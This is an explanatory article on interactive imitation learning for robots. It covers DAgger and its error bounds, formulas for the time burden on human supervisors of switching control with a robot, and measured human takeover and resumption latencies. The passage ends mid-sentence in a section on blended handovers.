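# Interactive imitation learning and the cost of switching control between a robot and its human supervisor

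## What is interactive imitation learning, and why does it need a person while the robot runs?

Imitation learning is a way of programming a robot by example. A person performs a task, a computer records what the person did in each situation, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces the behaviour. Interactive imitation learning keeps the person involved after that first recording. The robot attempts the task with the rule it has so far, the person supplies correct actions for the situations the robot gets into, and the algorithm trains again on the enlarged record. In many systems, the person makes these corrections by taking over the controls and later handing them back. Each change of control, in either direction, is a context switch. It interrupts the person and takes time, and researchers have come to treat the number of switches as a burden in its own right.

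### Learning by copying

*DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-armed household robot that folds laundry. The robot has to lift a crumpled shirt out of a basket, spread it on a table and fold it within five minutes. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including how the cloth lies, where it is creased and where the arms are. The robot observes only part of the state, through three camera views and readings from its joints, though much of the theory ignores the difference between the state and what the robot observes. An *action* is one command to the arms. A *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. The *supervisor*, called the "expert" in much of the literature, is the person who supplies correct actions, though in simulations a program often does this instead.

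The simplest way to get a policy is behaviour cloning. The supervisor folds shirts by remote control while the computer stores pairs of observation and action. A standard learning algorithm then adjusts the policy until its outputs match the stored actions, after which the supervisor is no longer needed. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, compare the set-up to spam filtering, where the algorithm also learns from examples labelled with the right answers.

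A robot's action changes what its cameras show a moment later, whereas a spam filter's verdict on one message doesn't affect which message arrives next. The robot therefore has to act in states that it reached by itself, even though its training examples come from states that the supervisor reached. Ross and his co-authors encountered this problem with a small drone that had to fly through a forest using a single camera. Human pilots steer round trees early, so most of the examples showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was a little worse than the pilots and sometimes ended up heading directly at a trunk, closer than any pilot had come. It needed to turn hard there, but the data contained no examples of such a turn.

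When a robot folds laundry, a slightly bad grasp leads to a misaligned edge, and the errors accumulate until the cloth is in a configuration that no demonstration contains. Su and colleagues trained their policy on about 5,000 hours of demonstrations and still collected human corrections for such failures. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding competition, reports that the organisers' dataset shows only clean, successful folds and none of these failures.

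### How small errors compound

Suppose the task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose also that the cloned policy disagrees with the supervisor with probability ε, averaged over the states the supervisor visits. If mistakes had no after-effects, one would expect Tε of them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behaviour cloning is much weaker than that. Writing J for the expected total cost of a policy, it reads

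J(learned policy) ≤ J(supervisor) + T²ε.

Until its first mistake, the robot is in states that the supervisor would also visit, so the chance of a first mistake, summed over all T steps, is at most Tε. After that mistake, the training data don't constrain the policy, and it may incur the full cost of 1 at each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. Multiplying these two bounds gives T²ε.

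One might suspect that real policies never do so badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. The program errs with probability ε when the previous item is correct, but at test time it has to work from its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is then

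T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, whereas a one per cent error rate would suggest only one. For small ε, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T²ε, so no proof can remove the square in general.

The problem is worse for robot arms, because their commands are continuous quantities. The 2010 argument counts each action as right or wrong, so a policy that turns a joint by 10.1 degrees where the supervisor turned it by 10 is wrong at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures errors by distance instead. It constructs a family of control problems in which the error during execution exceeds the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though disturbances die away by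 themselves and the supervisor's behaviour is smooth and predictable, because the demonstrations fit two different physical systems equally well, and actions that steady one destabilise the other. The result applies to smooth, deterministic policies that react only to the current state, and it no longer holds if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path.

Those exceptions matter in practice. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that two simple changes, executing several actions between observations and adding noise to the supervisor's actions during recording, prevent the exponential growth under suitable conditions without further feedback from the supervisor. The theoretical case for involving a person while the robot runs is therefore weaker than it was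 in 2011.

### DAgger, line by line

The remedy that shaped the field is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, from the 2011 paper by Ross and colleagues. It runs for N rounds. Round i goes like this:

1. Set a mixing parameter βᵢ between 0 and 1. At each step the robot will execute the supervisor's action with probability βᵢ and the current policy's action otherwise. Normally β₁ = 1, so the opening round consists of ordinary demonstrations.
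2. Roll out this mixture: let the robot run for T steps, as many times as the budget allows, and store every state it visits.
3. Obtain from the supervisor the correct action for every stored state, whoever was in control when the robot got there.
4. Add these labelled states to the ones from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

After the last round, keep whichever of the policies performs best on validation data.

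Unlike behaviour cloning, this method divides the work between steps 2 and 3. The robot's own policy determines which states enter the dataset, and the supervisor determines the right action in each. If the robot tends to let a sleeve slip, the next round's data will contain slipped sleeves together with the action that corrects the slip.

The mixing parameter is a concession to bad early policies, which would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better policy never visits. One can shrink it geometrically, βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ for some p below 1, or drop it to zero straight after the opening round, which Ross and his co-authors found often works best. Step 4 does more mathematical work than it seems to. Always choosing the policy that fits all the data so far is a known strategy in online learning, the theory of repeated decisions under changing losses, and for suitable loss functions it has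 "no regret": over many rounds its average loss approaches that of the best single policy picked in hindsight. The guarantee follows from this property. Among the policies that DAgger trains there is one with

J(learned policy) ≤ J(supervisor) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the average error of the best policy available in hindsight, measured over the states the robot visited in all N rounds instead of the supervisor's states. The new symbol u is the most that one wrong action, in any state the robot might reach, can add to the total cost if the supervisor acts from then on. The core of the proof replaces the supervisor with the learned policy one step at a time. A replacement makes a difference only where the two disagree, which happens with average probability ε, and it then adds at most u, so T steps add at most uTε.

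With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 2, the bound for behaviour cloning is 100² × 0.01 = 100, and the bound for DAgger is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, plus the constant. No policy can lose more than 100 in 100 steps, so the behaviour cloning bound does not rule out failure at every step. Leaving aside the constant, the DAgger bound limits the loss to the equivalent of two failed steps.

DAgger's advantage depends on u. If the supervisor can smooth out a misplaced corner and lose only two steps, u is about 2. If the shirt slides off the table, which Su and colleagues count as a failed trial, the robot loses every remaining step, so u is close to T and uTε is roughly T²ε again. DAgger therefore has an advantage on tasks where a competent person could still recover from the robot's mistake.

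The comparison also favours DAgger by using the same ε for both methods. States that follow a mistake often require more complicated actions than those in a clean run, so a policy may well fit them less accurately. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated case in which this prevents DAgger from ever matching the supervisor. A point-like robot has to reach a target, and its errors carry it into a region where it is four times as heavy and needs a different steering rule. The policy is a single linear rule, which cannot fit both regions. Ordinary demonstrations never enter the heavy region, so behaviour cloning learns the task.

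The theorem assumes that the loss function is bounded and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point). Regularised linear regression meets this condition, but the training loss of a neural network does not. The theorem also assumes that the mixing parameter falls at least geometrically and that the labels are what the supervisor would really do. The stated version requires unlimited roll-outs in each round and on the order of uT rounds, which is 200 in the example before constants and logarithms. With only a few roll-outs per round, it requires on the order of u²T² rounds, or 40,000. The experiments of 2011 used 20 rounds, and the forest drone had three. *Physical AI* (2026), a recent survey, therefore warns against reading the bounds as a promise about performance on finite data. The bounds explain why labels on the robot's own states should help, but experiments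 are needed to measure how much.

### The driving game and Super Mario

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human steered a kart round a track that floats in space, and a linear controller learned to set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and few showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger collected about 1,000 labelled images per round. Its controller almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never fell after fifteen. A controller trained with an earlier interactive method, from the 2010 paper, still fell about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

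In Super Mario Bros. the supervisor was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned Mario often got stuck when it ended up right against one. DAgger's training data soon included that situation. Its Mario covered 2,980 units when the planner's share of control ended after the first round, and 3,030 when that share halved every round, on stages that were on average 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

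The Mario experiment required 5,000 labels per round for twenty rounds, 100,000 in all. A planning program can provide them without effort.

### Labelling without control

Human supervisors have trouble giving accurate labels, as well as enough of them. After the first round, when β is zero, the robot drives and the system records the supervisor's commands without carrying them out. The pilots in the forest study worked a joystick while the drone flew on its own policy. They could easily tell whether it should go left or right, but they could not see how it would have responded to their command, and they tended to turn too sharply. Ross and colleagues observed that performance can drop quickly once the policy starts to copy these exaggerated turns. The pilots also reacted late, because they had to respond to whatever the drone did instead of carrying out their own plan.

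To help pilots, the team added a line on the screen showing roughly where their command would have taken the drone, and let them label a recording afterwards at a third of the original speed. With these aids, after three rounds of DAgger the pilot no longer had to step in during indoor tests. However, a minute of flight takes three minutes to label at that speed, and faster flights need an even slower replay.

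Laskey and colleagues measured how far such labels differ from what people do when they are in control. Ten students each trained two policies for a robot arm that had to push one object clear of a cluster. For the first policy, each student gave 60 demonstrations with a game controller. For the second, which used DAgger, each gave 20 demonstrations and then labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts with a mouse while watching video at half speed. The policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60 per cent of the time and the DAgger policies about 40 per cent. Afterwards, five of the students drove the arm again and then tried to reproduce their commands through the labelling screen. The correlation between their commands and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward and backward movement, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

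This was a pilot study with one task and one labelling interface. Bad labels may not explain the whole gap in success, because the robot's own attempts also contained awkward states that are harder to learn from. The correlations are stronger evidence, because they compare people with themselves on the same movements. A simulation in the same paper also suggests that label quality matters, since DAgger and plain demonstrations did equally well with a flawless program as supervisor and a sufficiently flexible policy.

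Keeping β above zero lets some of a person's commands take effect, which might give them some feeling for the robot, but Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* that it creates a different problem. Control switches at random between person and robot from one step to the next, and to the driver of a car the steering seems to lag. People are sensitive to such delays and change their behaviour, often by overcorrecting. In the team's simulated driving task, β started at 0.85 and shrank by a factor of 0.85 each round, so by the fifth round fewer than half of the driver's commands reached the car. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels had deteriorated, though they did not measure the labels separately. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) raises the same objection to constant switching, so the problem is not limited to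 the linear controllers of 2011.

Kelly and colleagues concluded that people give better labels when they have uninterrupted control. Their system let the driver take full control of the wheel and hand it back afterwards.

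## How is the supervisor's burden counted?

A supervisor who is busy with something else cannot correct a robot at once. They have to break off their own work, get to the controls and find out what has gone wrong, and afterwards they have to find their way back into what they were doing. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, add this lost time to the time spent on the corrections themselves. They define the supervisor burden as

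B = L·C + D.

C is the expected number of context switches, in both directions, per episode (one attempt at the task). D is the expected number of actions the supervisor performs per episode. L is the switching latency, the time lost in a single switch. One unit of time is the time the supervisor needs for one action.

Because L is counted in robot actions, it depends on how often the robot acts. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to reach the controls, L is 10 for a robot that takes one action per second, but 50 in the kart-racing game, where the controller steered five times a second. Values of L from different tasks can be compared only after converting them to seconds.

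The formula is part of an optimisation problem. A designer chooses a robot policy and a gate, the rule that decides who is in control, so as to

minimise the imitation error, subject to B ≤ Γ.

The imitation error is the expected distance between the robot's action and the supervisor's, summed over the states that the robot's own policy visits. The supervisor sets the cap Γ on their burden according to how much time they are willing to give. If Γ = 60 and each switch of control counts as L = 5, a supervisor who intervenes once can perform 50 actions, because the two switches use up 10. If they intervene five times, the ten switches use up 50, leaving only 10 actions from which the robot can learn.

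### Ten short interventions or two long ones

Hoque and colleagues illustrate the formula with a supervisor who takes control ten times for two actions each. That makes 20 switches and 20 actions, so the burden is 20L + 20. If the supervisor instead takes control twice for ten actions each, the burden is 4L + 20. At L = 1 the totals are 40 and 24, and at L = 10 they are 220 and 60. As L grows, the ratio of the two burdens approaches five but never reaches it, because the longer interventions need a fifth of the switches but the same number of actions.

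In a follow-up, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, write the burden differently:

B = C′·(L′ + I).

C′ is the number of switches from the robot to the supervisor, L′ is the combined latency of switching to the supervisor and back, and I is the expected number of actions per intervention. The primes are added here to distinguish these symbols from C and L. If every intervention ends with a handover to the robot, then C = 2C′, L = L′/2 and D = C′·I, so L·C + D equals C′·L′ + C′·I. Mixing the two conventions causes large errors. With a round-trip latency of 10, the burden of ten two-action interventions is 10 × (10 + 2) = 120, but multiplying that latency by all 20 switches gives a total of 220.

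The conversion is slightly off when an episode ends with the supervisor still in control, because the supervisor never hands control back. This happened when Hoque and colleagues tested a real fabric-folding robot. They ran ten trials per gate and counted 53 switches under one gate and 21 under another. Every trial began under robot control and both totals are odd, so at least one trial under each gate ended with the human in control.

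The cap on the supervisor's burden, B, is hard to enforce directly, so ThriftyDAgger limits the number of interventions instead. This keeps the burden down only if the latency of each switch, L, is large enough that switching accounts for most of the burden.

### The latency at which one method becomes cheaper

Methods that switch less often tend to keep the supervisor in control for longer, and then the better choice depends on L. Suppose method 1 needs C₁ switches and D₁ actions, and method 2 needs C₂ switches and D₂ actions, with C₁ smaller than C₂. Method 1 costs the supervisor less time when

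L·C₁ + D₁ < L·C₂ + D₂.

Collecting the terms in L gives L·(C₂ − C₁) > D₁ − D₂. The cutoff latency is therefore

L* = (D₁ − D₂) / (C₂ − C₁),

or zero if this number is negative. It is the number of extra actions the supervisor performs for each switch avoided. If the two long interventions in the example took 20 actions each instead of ten, the burdens would be 4L + 40 and 20L + 20, and L* would be 20/16 = 1.25. In the fabric trials, the gate with 21 switches needed 43 supervisor actions and the gate with 53 switches needed 34, so L* is 9/32, or 0.28, the value that Hoque and colleagues report. With round-trip latencies, every cutoff doubles.

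L* also depends on which episodes are included in the averages. For a simulated task in which a robot threads a ring over a peg, Hoque and colleagues average over successful episodes only, because failed ones run to the time limit and distort the counts. By this measure, ThriftyDAgger needs 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per episode, while SafeDAgger, an older algorithm, needs 3.89 and 19.8, which puts L* at about 4.0. Over all 10,000 steps of training, including failed episodes, ThriftyDAgger needs 84 interventions and 4,153 actions, while SafeDAgger needs 334 and 1,540, which raises L* to 5.2. Neither value reflects how well the trained robots perform, so a method can burden the supervisor less at every latency and still be the worse choice.

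### Other measures of human effort

Many experiments report a simple measure of burden. *Easy-IIL* (B. Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the intervention rate, the number of human actions divided by the number of all actions in the training data, including the initial demonstrations. Ten interventions of two actions each give the same rate as two interventions of ten actions each. The rate also falls if the robot merely becomes slower, since 20 human actions are 20 per cent of a 100-step episode but 10 per cent of a 200-step one.

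Return on human effort, or ROHE, divides what the robots achieve by the help they receive. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, introduced it for N robots that share M supervisors:

ROHE = expected value of (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

Human time includes both remote control and "hard resets", in which a person physically frees a robot that can't continue. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. The model assumes that supervisors always know what is going on and move between robots instantly, so switches add nothing to human time and can affect ROHE only through the robots' performance. When the team cut the minimum length of an intervention from five steps to one, ROHE fell, which they attribute to supervisors handing back control too early. The ratio becomes erratic when human time is close to zero. Early in a simulated hand-manipulation experiment,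 one variant of the algorithm scored well despite completing very few tasks, apparently because it had asked for almost no help.

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapted the measure to a single robot:

normalised ROHE = success rate / (1 + H/T).

They define H as the number of human interventions and T as the number of time steps. Later papers keep the formula but change what the letters mean. Zhang and colleagues derive their intervention rate from the formula's denominator, but count human actions instead of interventions. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) defines H/T as the share of episodes in which the supervisor intervenes. The supervisor keeps control until the end of the episode, so each episode has at most one takeover, which counts the same whether it lasts five steps or five hundred. A robot that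 never asks for help and succeeds half the time therefore scores 0.5, the same as a robot that hands over in every episode to a person who always succeeds, although the second robot takes up far more of its supervisor's time.

A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. A robot attempts a task 20 times, for 100 steps each, and succeeds 18 times with help. The supervisor performs 200 actions in total, across ten of the attempts. These actions are divided into either 20 or 40 interventions, and the supervisor hands control back to the robot at the end of each one.

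| Measure | 20 interventions | 40 interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor burden per attempt, with L = 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Intervention rate (share of human actions) | 10% | 10% |
| Fleet ROHE, one robot and one person, human time in hundreds of steps | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Normalised ROHE, with H as interventions and T as steps | 0.891 | 0.882 |
| ROHE per episode | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Doubling the number of switches raises the burden by half, but it lowers Liu and colleagues' measure by one per cent and leaves the other measures unchanged. A high ROHE is therefore not evidence that a method interrupts people less often.

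The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. In Raw-TLX, the version Zhang and colleagues used, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100, and the score is the unweighted average. No scale covers interruptions, though these may show up as frustration or mental demand. Hoque and colleagues used only the frustration and mental demand scales, rated from 1 to 5, in a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots. Participants rated SafeDAgger, which interrupted them 22 times per session on average, worse than LazyDAgger, which interrupted them ten times. But they also rated HG-DAgger worse than LazyDAgger, although they chose when to step in and did so only about 11 times. The researchers suspect this was because participants had to watch three robots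 at once. A workload score can thus reflect a burden that B misses, but it cannot separate the cost of switching from other strain.

### What the formula leaves out

B has no term for time spent watching. In the three-robot study, participants using HG-DAgger were at the controls for 533 seconds on average, but they had to pay attention for the whole 793-second session. B may count some of the remaining 260 seconds as switching, but it leaves out the rest, which was monitoring. This makes any method in which the supervisor decides when to take over look less burdensome than it is. The intervention rate also leaves out monitoring. Zhang and colleagues cut that rate nine- to tenfold by letting a second program do most of the correcting, but a person still had to monitor the robot in case both programs failed.

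Besides taking time, an interruption may also harm the work it interrupts. When no robot needed help, participants in the three-robot study played a memory game with face-down cards. On average, they found 17.7 pairs under SafeDAgger, 20.9 under LazyDAgger and 33.0 under ThriftyDAgger, which interrupted them only eight times. Most of that difference reflects how long they could play. Dividing the average scores by the average time away from the controls gives 6.4, 6.5 and 7.6 pairs a minute. The pace was nearly the same under SafeDAgger as under LazyDAgger, despite SafeDAgger's extra interruptions. With ten participants and one game, the study is weak evidence for or against such harm.

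The count also omits fatigue, since the hundredth switch of the day adds the same L as the first. Zhang and colleagues point out that a tired supervisor may provide worse data, so fatigue could increase the imitation error as well as the burden.

If latency varies at random, the formula still works with the average latency. A single average is not enough, however, if the average depends on the method. A person whom the robot calls twice a day may need longer to understand the situation than one whom it calls every few minutes. If the average latency per switch is L₁ for the two long interventions and L₂ for the ten short ones, the burdens are 4L₁ + 20 and 20L₂ + 20. The long interventions then impose less burden only if L₁ is less than five times L₂, so a single cutoff latency no longer describes the comparison. Whether real takeover times differ this much would have to be measured.

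Finally, Hoque and colleagues assume that the task can be paused while control changes hands, so latency takes up only the supervisor's time. A shirt on a table stays where it is, and the ring-and-peg simulation paused in supervisor mode until the person pressed a key. A car, however, keeps moving, and the policy that needed correcting controls it during the delay. In the simulated driving experiments in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), supervisors sometimes failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover by itself, and in some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash.

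Late takeovers also teach the robot less, because the corrections show how to escape a bad situation but not how to avoid it. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot supervised by a program, and varied the delay by changing how much accumulated error the program tolerated before it stepped in. With equal amounts of expert data, HG-DAgger reached an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. For a task that nobody can pause, a longer delay can therefore increase the imitation error that the optimisation problem is meant to minimise, even if B stays under its cap.

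## How long does a takeover take, and can it be shortened?

The switching latency L combines several steps into one number. The supervisor notices the request, leaves their own work, understands the situation, aligns their hands with the controls and makes a first correction. Afterwards they hand control back and resume what they were doing. Psychologists and traffic researchers have measured most of these steps, though mainly in people pressing keys or sitting in driving simulators.

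### Changing tasks in the laboratory

Some experiments isolate the mental change from one task to another. In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, Rogers and Monsell (1995) showed people a letter and a digit side by side. On each trial, the pair moved clockwise to the next quarter of the screen. Participants classified the digit as even or odd when the pair was in the upper half, and the letter as a vowel or a consonant when it was in the lower half. The task therefore changed on every second trial, and participants always knew which task was next. They still responded more slowly and made more mistakes when the task had just changed. According to *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, a review by Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010), the slowdown in such predictable sequences usually affects only the first trial after the switch.

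Switching tasks delays a person's response by a fraction of a second. *Practice and Preparation Time Facilitate System-Switching in Perceptual Categorization* reports an average delay of 168 milliseconds in one set of conditions. Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003) concludes that preparation reduces the delay but does not eliminate it. *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?* cites an experiment in which the delay was 78 milliseconds when people had about a third of a second to prepare, and 53 milliseconds when they had one and a quarter seconds.

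Several findings in the review by Kiesel and colleagues are relevant to robot supervision. People who choose when to switch tasks are still slowed by switching, so letting the supervisor decide when to take over probably doesn't remove the delay. A cue telling people to continue the same task also slows their next response. And people take longer over a block of trials that mixes two tasks than over a block with only one, possibly because they have to keep both sets of rules in mind. The burden formula omits this last effect because it counts lost time only when control switches between the robot and the supervisor.

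A robot controlled 30 times a second takes five actions in 168 milliseconds. This delay comes from the mental change alone, since the participants already had their hands on the keys and each new stimulus contained everything they needed to know.

### From the request to the first correction

Research on automated driving covers more of the sequence. A conditionally automated car drives itself, leaving the driver free to do something else, but asks the driver to take over when it reaches a situation it can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent. The average across 520 cases in the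 literature is 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, tried to explain this variation. They collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of which used simulators. They compared conditions within studies, correlated conditions with takeover times across studies, and combined the two approaches in a single statistical model. All three analyses produced the same results. Drivers took over sooner when the request came as a sound or a vibration than when it was only visible or there was no request. They took over later if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already been through a takeover in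 the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

Takeover time varies with urgency, so it cannot be treated as a fixed human reaction time. In an earlier review that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues cite, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds to respond, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. At the extremes, participants in one study braked for a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds, and participants in another took 19.8 seconds when a countdown gave them a full minute. People seem to use much of the time they have, so a long takeover does not always mean they needed that long.

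Individual takeover times also vary widely. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* reports a mean of 3.98 seconds and a range from 1.10 to 16.30. A few very slow responses pull the mean above the median, by about 12 per cent in the studies for which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues had both figures. The supervisor's total burden depends on the mean, so a researcher who measures L as a median will underestimate that burden. If the robot keeps moving during the takeover, the slowest responses matter more than the mean or the median.

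The first input also comes before the driver is fully in control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* divides 540 takeovers into two stages. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press a button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The second stage varied much more, from almost nothing to 21.20 seconds, compared with 1.95 to 5.55 seconds for the first.

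Part of the reason may be that drivers act before they understand what is going on. In many experiments, distracted drivers get seven seconds' notice, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still have low situation awareness in that time, meaning a poor grasp of what is around them and what it is about to do. Researchers recommend notice periods of 5 to 15 seconds, which on average exceed the measured takeover time by six seconds.

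Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, studied how people resume a task that has changed while they were looking elsewhere. Their 110 participants tracked five red dots among seven black ones as all twelve moved slowly across a screen. On most trials the dots then disappeared for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the participants checked sums. When the dots came back, they had moved on and were all black, and the participants had to pick out the five targets. The longer the break, the longer people took to make their first choice and the more mistakes they made. After 30 seconds they found an average of 2.53 targets, compared with the 2.08 expected from guessing.

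The researchers also tested each participant's working memory and visual search speed. People with better working memory were more accurate however long the break was. After breaks of 15 or 30 seconds, however, only visual search speed predicted how quickly participants restarted, which suggests that they had to work out the state of the scene again by looking at it. A supervisor who last saw the robot some minutes ago is in a similar position, so clear camera views may help most after a long absence, though the experiment did not test any such aid.

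### Returning to interrupted work

Driving studies time the handover from car to driver and end before control returns to the car. Handing control back to a robot may take only a button press, but the supervisor must first judge that the robot can continue, and afterwards must resume their own work.

*The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* reports that people took 2.00 seconds to resume a procedure with a fixed order of steps after short interruptions and 3.65 seconds after long ones. These figures include the time the next step would have taken anyway, so they overstate the delay caused by the interruption. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* subtracts that time and finds a delay of about half a second: 485 milliseconds when the interruption came before the second part of the task, 639 before the third and 515 before the fourth. In this study, the length of the interruption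 made no significant difference.

The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results on whether long interruptions are worse, and both used short, well-defined tasks. Resuming a half-written argument may take much longer than remembering the next step of a procedure.

### What applies to robots

The direction of these effects probably carries over from drivers to robot supervisors better than their size does. A sound probably attracts a supervisor's attention as it does a driver's, and full hands probably delay supervisors too. Practice should also help, and supervisors who correct a robot dozens of times a day get far more of it than participants in a driving experiment.

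The times measured in driving studies are more doubtful as a guide to robot supervision. A driver already sits at the controls of a familiar machine, facing the road. A robot's supervisor may have to cross the room, put on gloves or a headset, and make sense of several camera images. If they look after several robots, they also have to recall which task this one was doing, a step that driving experiments don't include because a driver has only one car. The difference is larger still because a driver has to act within seconds, whereas a supervisor can often leave a paused robot waiting while they finish a sentence. The driving averages are therefore more plausible as a lower limit than as a typical value, at least for supervisors who are doing something else when the request comes.

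Takeovers may be closer to the manufacturers' 1.14 seconds, or even shorter, when supervisors watch the robot continuously. These supervisors don't have to notice a request or put other work aside, and they have seen the problem develop. However, watching continuously is a strain.

### Converting seconds into L

L is measured in robot actions, so a three-second switch has an L of 90 for a robot that acts 30 times a second, but 0.6 for a pick-and-place robot that takes five seconds per action.

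L is the average of the time to take over and the time to resume other work. The table combines the measurements above into low, middle and high estimates. The low estimate uses the manufacturers' takeover times and the shortest resumption time, and the high estimate uses the takeover time from the two-stage driving study and the resumption time after long interruptions. These estimates are illustrations, since no experiment measured both times in the same people.

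| Estimate | Taking over + resuming | Average per switch | L at 30 actions per second | L at 5 actions per second | L at one action per 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.14 + 0.49 s | 0.8 s | 24 | 4.1 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 2.72 + 2.00 s | 2.4 s | 71 | 12 | 0.47 |
| High | 7.01 + 3.65 s | 5.3 s | 160 | 27 | 1.1 |

How much switching matters depends on how long a switch takes compared with the correction it allows. A large L alone does not mean that switching matters more, because corrections are also counted in actions, and a fast robot needs more actions for the same movement. A ten-second correction is 300 actions for the fastest robot in the table and two for the slowest. In the middle estimate, the two switches around that correction add 4.7 seconds, or 47 per cent, for either robot.

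Cutoff latencies need the same conversion to seconds. The cutoff of about 4.0 for the simulated ring-and-peg task would be 0.13 seconds if the robot performed 30 actions a second, and 20 seconds if each action took five seconds. All three estimates are above 0.13 seconds and far below 20 seconds, so the cutoff doesn't show which method takes less of a person's time unless we also know how often the robot acts.

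With current robots, it can also be unclear what counts as one action. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The robot receives 30 commands a second, but the policy processes new camera images only once every 25 commands. Three seconds is therefore 90 actions if one counts commands, or 3.6 if one counts the policy's decisions. Either convention works as long as L and the supervisor's actions use the same one.

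### Giving notice and choosing the moment

A robot that can predict that it will need help could warn its supervisor. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* reports an experiment in which drivers took over faster when the two warning stages were five or seven seconds apart than when they were three or nine. A shorter interval presumably leaves drivers unprepared, while a longer one may lead them to turn back to what they were doing. The benefit appeared only in drivers who scored low on neuroticism, so a single interval may not suit everyone.

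The robot could also wait for a convenient moment, which the resumption experiments suggest saves between a tenth of a second and one second per interruption. In the acronym study, people who had learned the procedure with an acronym resumed in 1.8 seconds when interrupted in the middle of it, and in 2.7 seconds otherwise. The robot might save more time by avoiding periods when the supervisor is overloaded. Giolando and Adams (2026), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, attached heart-rate, eye-tracking and other sensors to 64 people who supervised a simulated aircraft and walked between workstations to handle its different tasks. Their model used up to four minutes of sensor-based workload estimates to predict workload one to four minutes ahead with moderate accuracy.

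It is too early to say whether this would help robot supervisors. The researchers compared the predictions with workload values from modelling software. Workload changed every seven and a half minutes on one of three fixed schedules, which is more regular than in most jobs. The researchers also did not use the predictions to time any requests.

### Rewinding, aligning and blending

Once the supervisor is at the controls, their hands are rarely in the same position as the robot's. Zhu, Yao and colleagues had this problem with a two-armed robot whose hands each have 20 movable joints. The operator wears gloves, and the angle of each finger joint sets the angle of the matching robot joint. If the robot is gripping a marker pen while the operator's hand is open, an abrupt change of control makes the robot's fingers jump, and the robot may drop the pen. The recording also begins with the operator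 closing their hand to match the robot's, so the policy learns a movement unrelated to correcting the mistake.

The team divides the handover into three steps. The system stores the last five seconds of the robot's movements, and when the operator sees that an attempt is about to fail, they choose a point within that period and the robot returns to it. A display then shows the operator's pose beside the robot's so that the operator can match it. Finally, the operator takes over and the system blends the two sets of hand commands over two seconds. If s is the number of seconds since the takeover, the robot's hand receives

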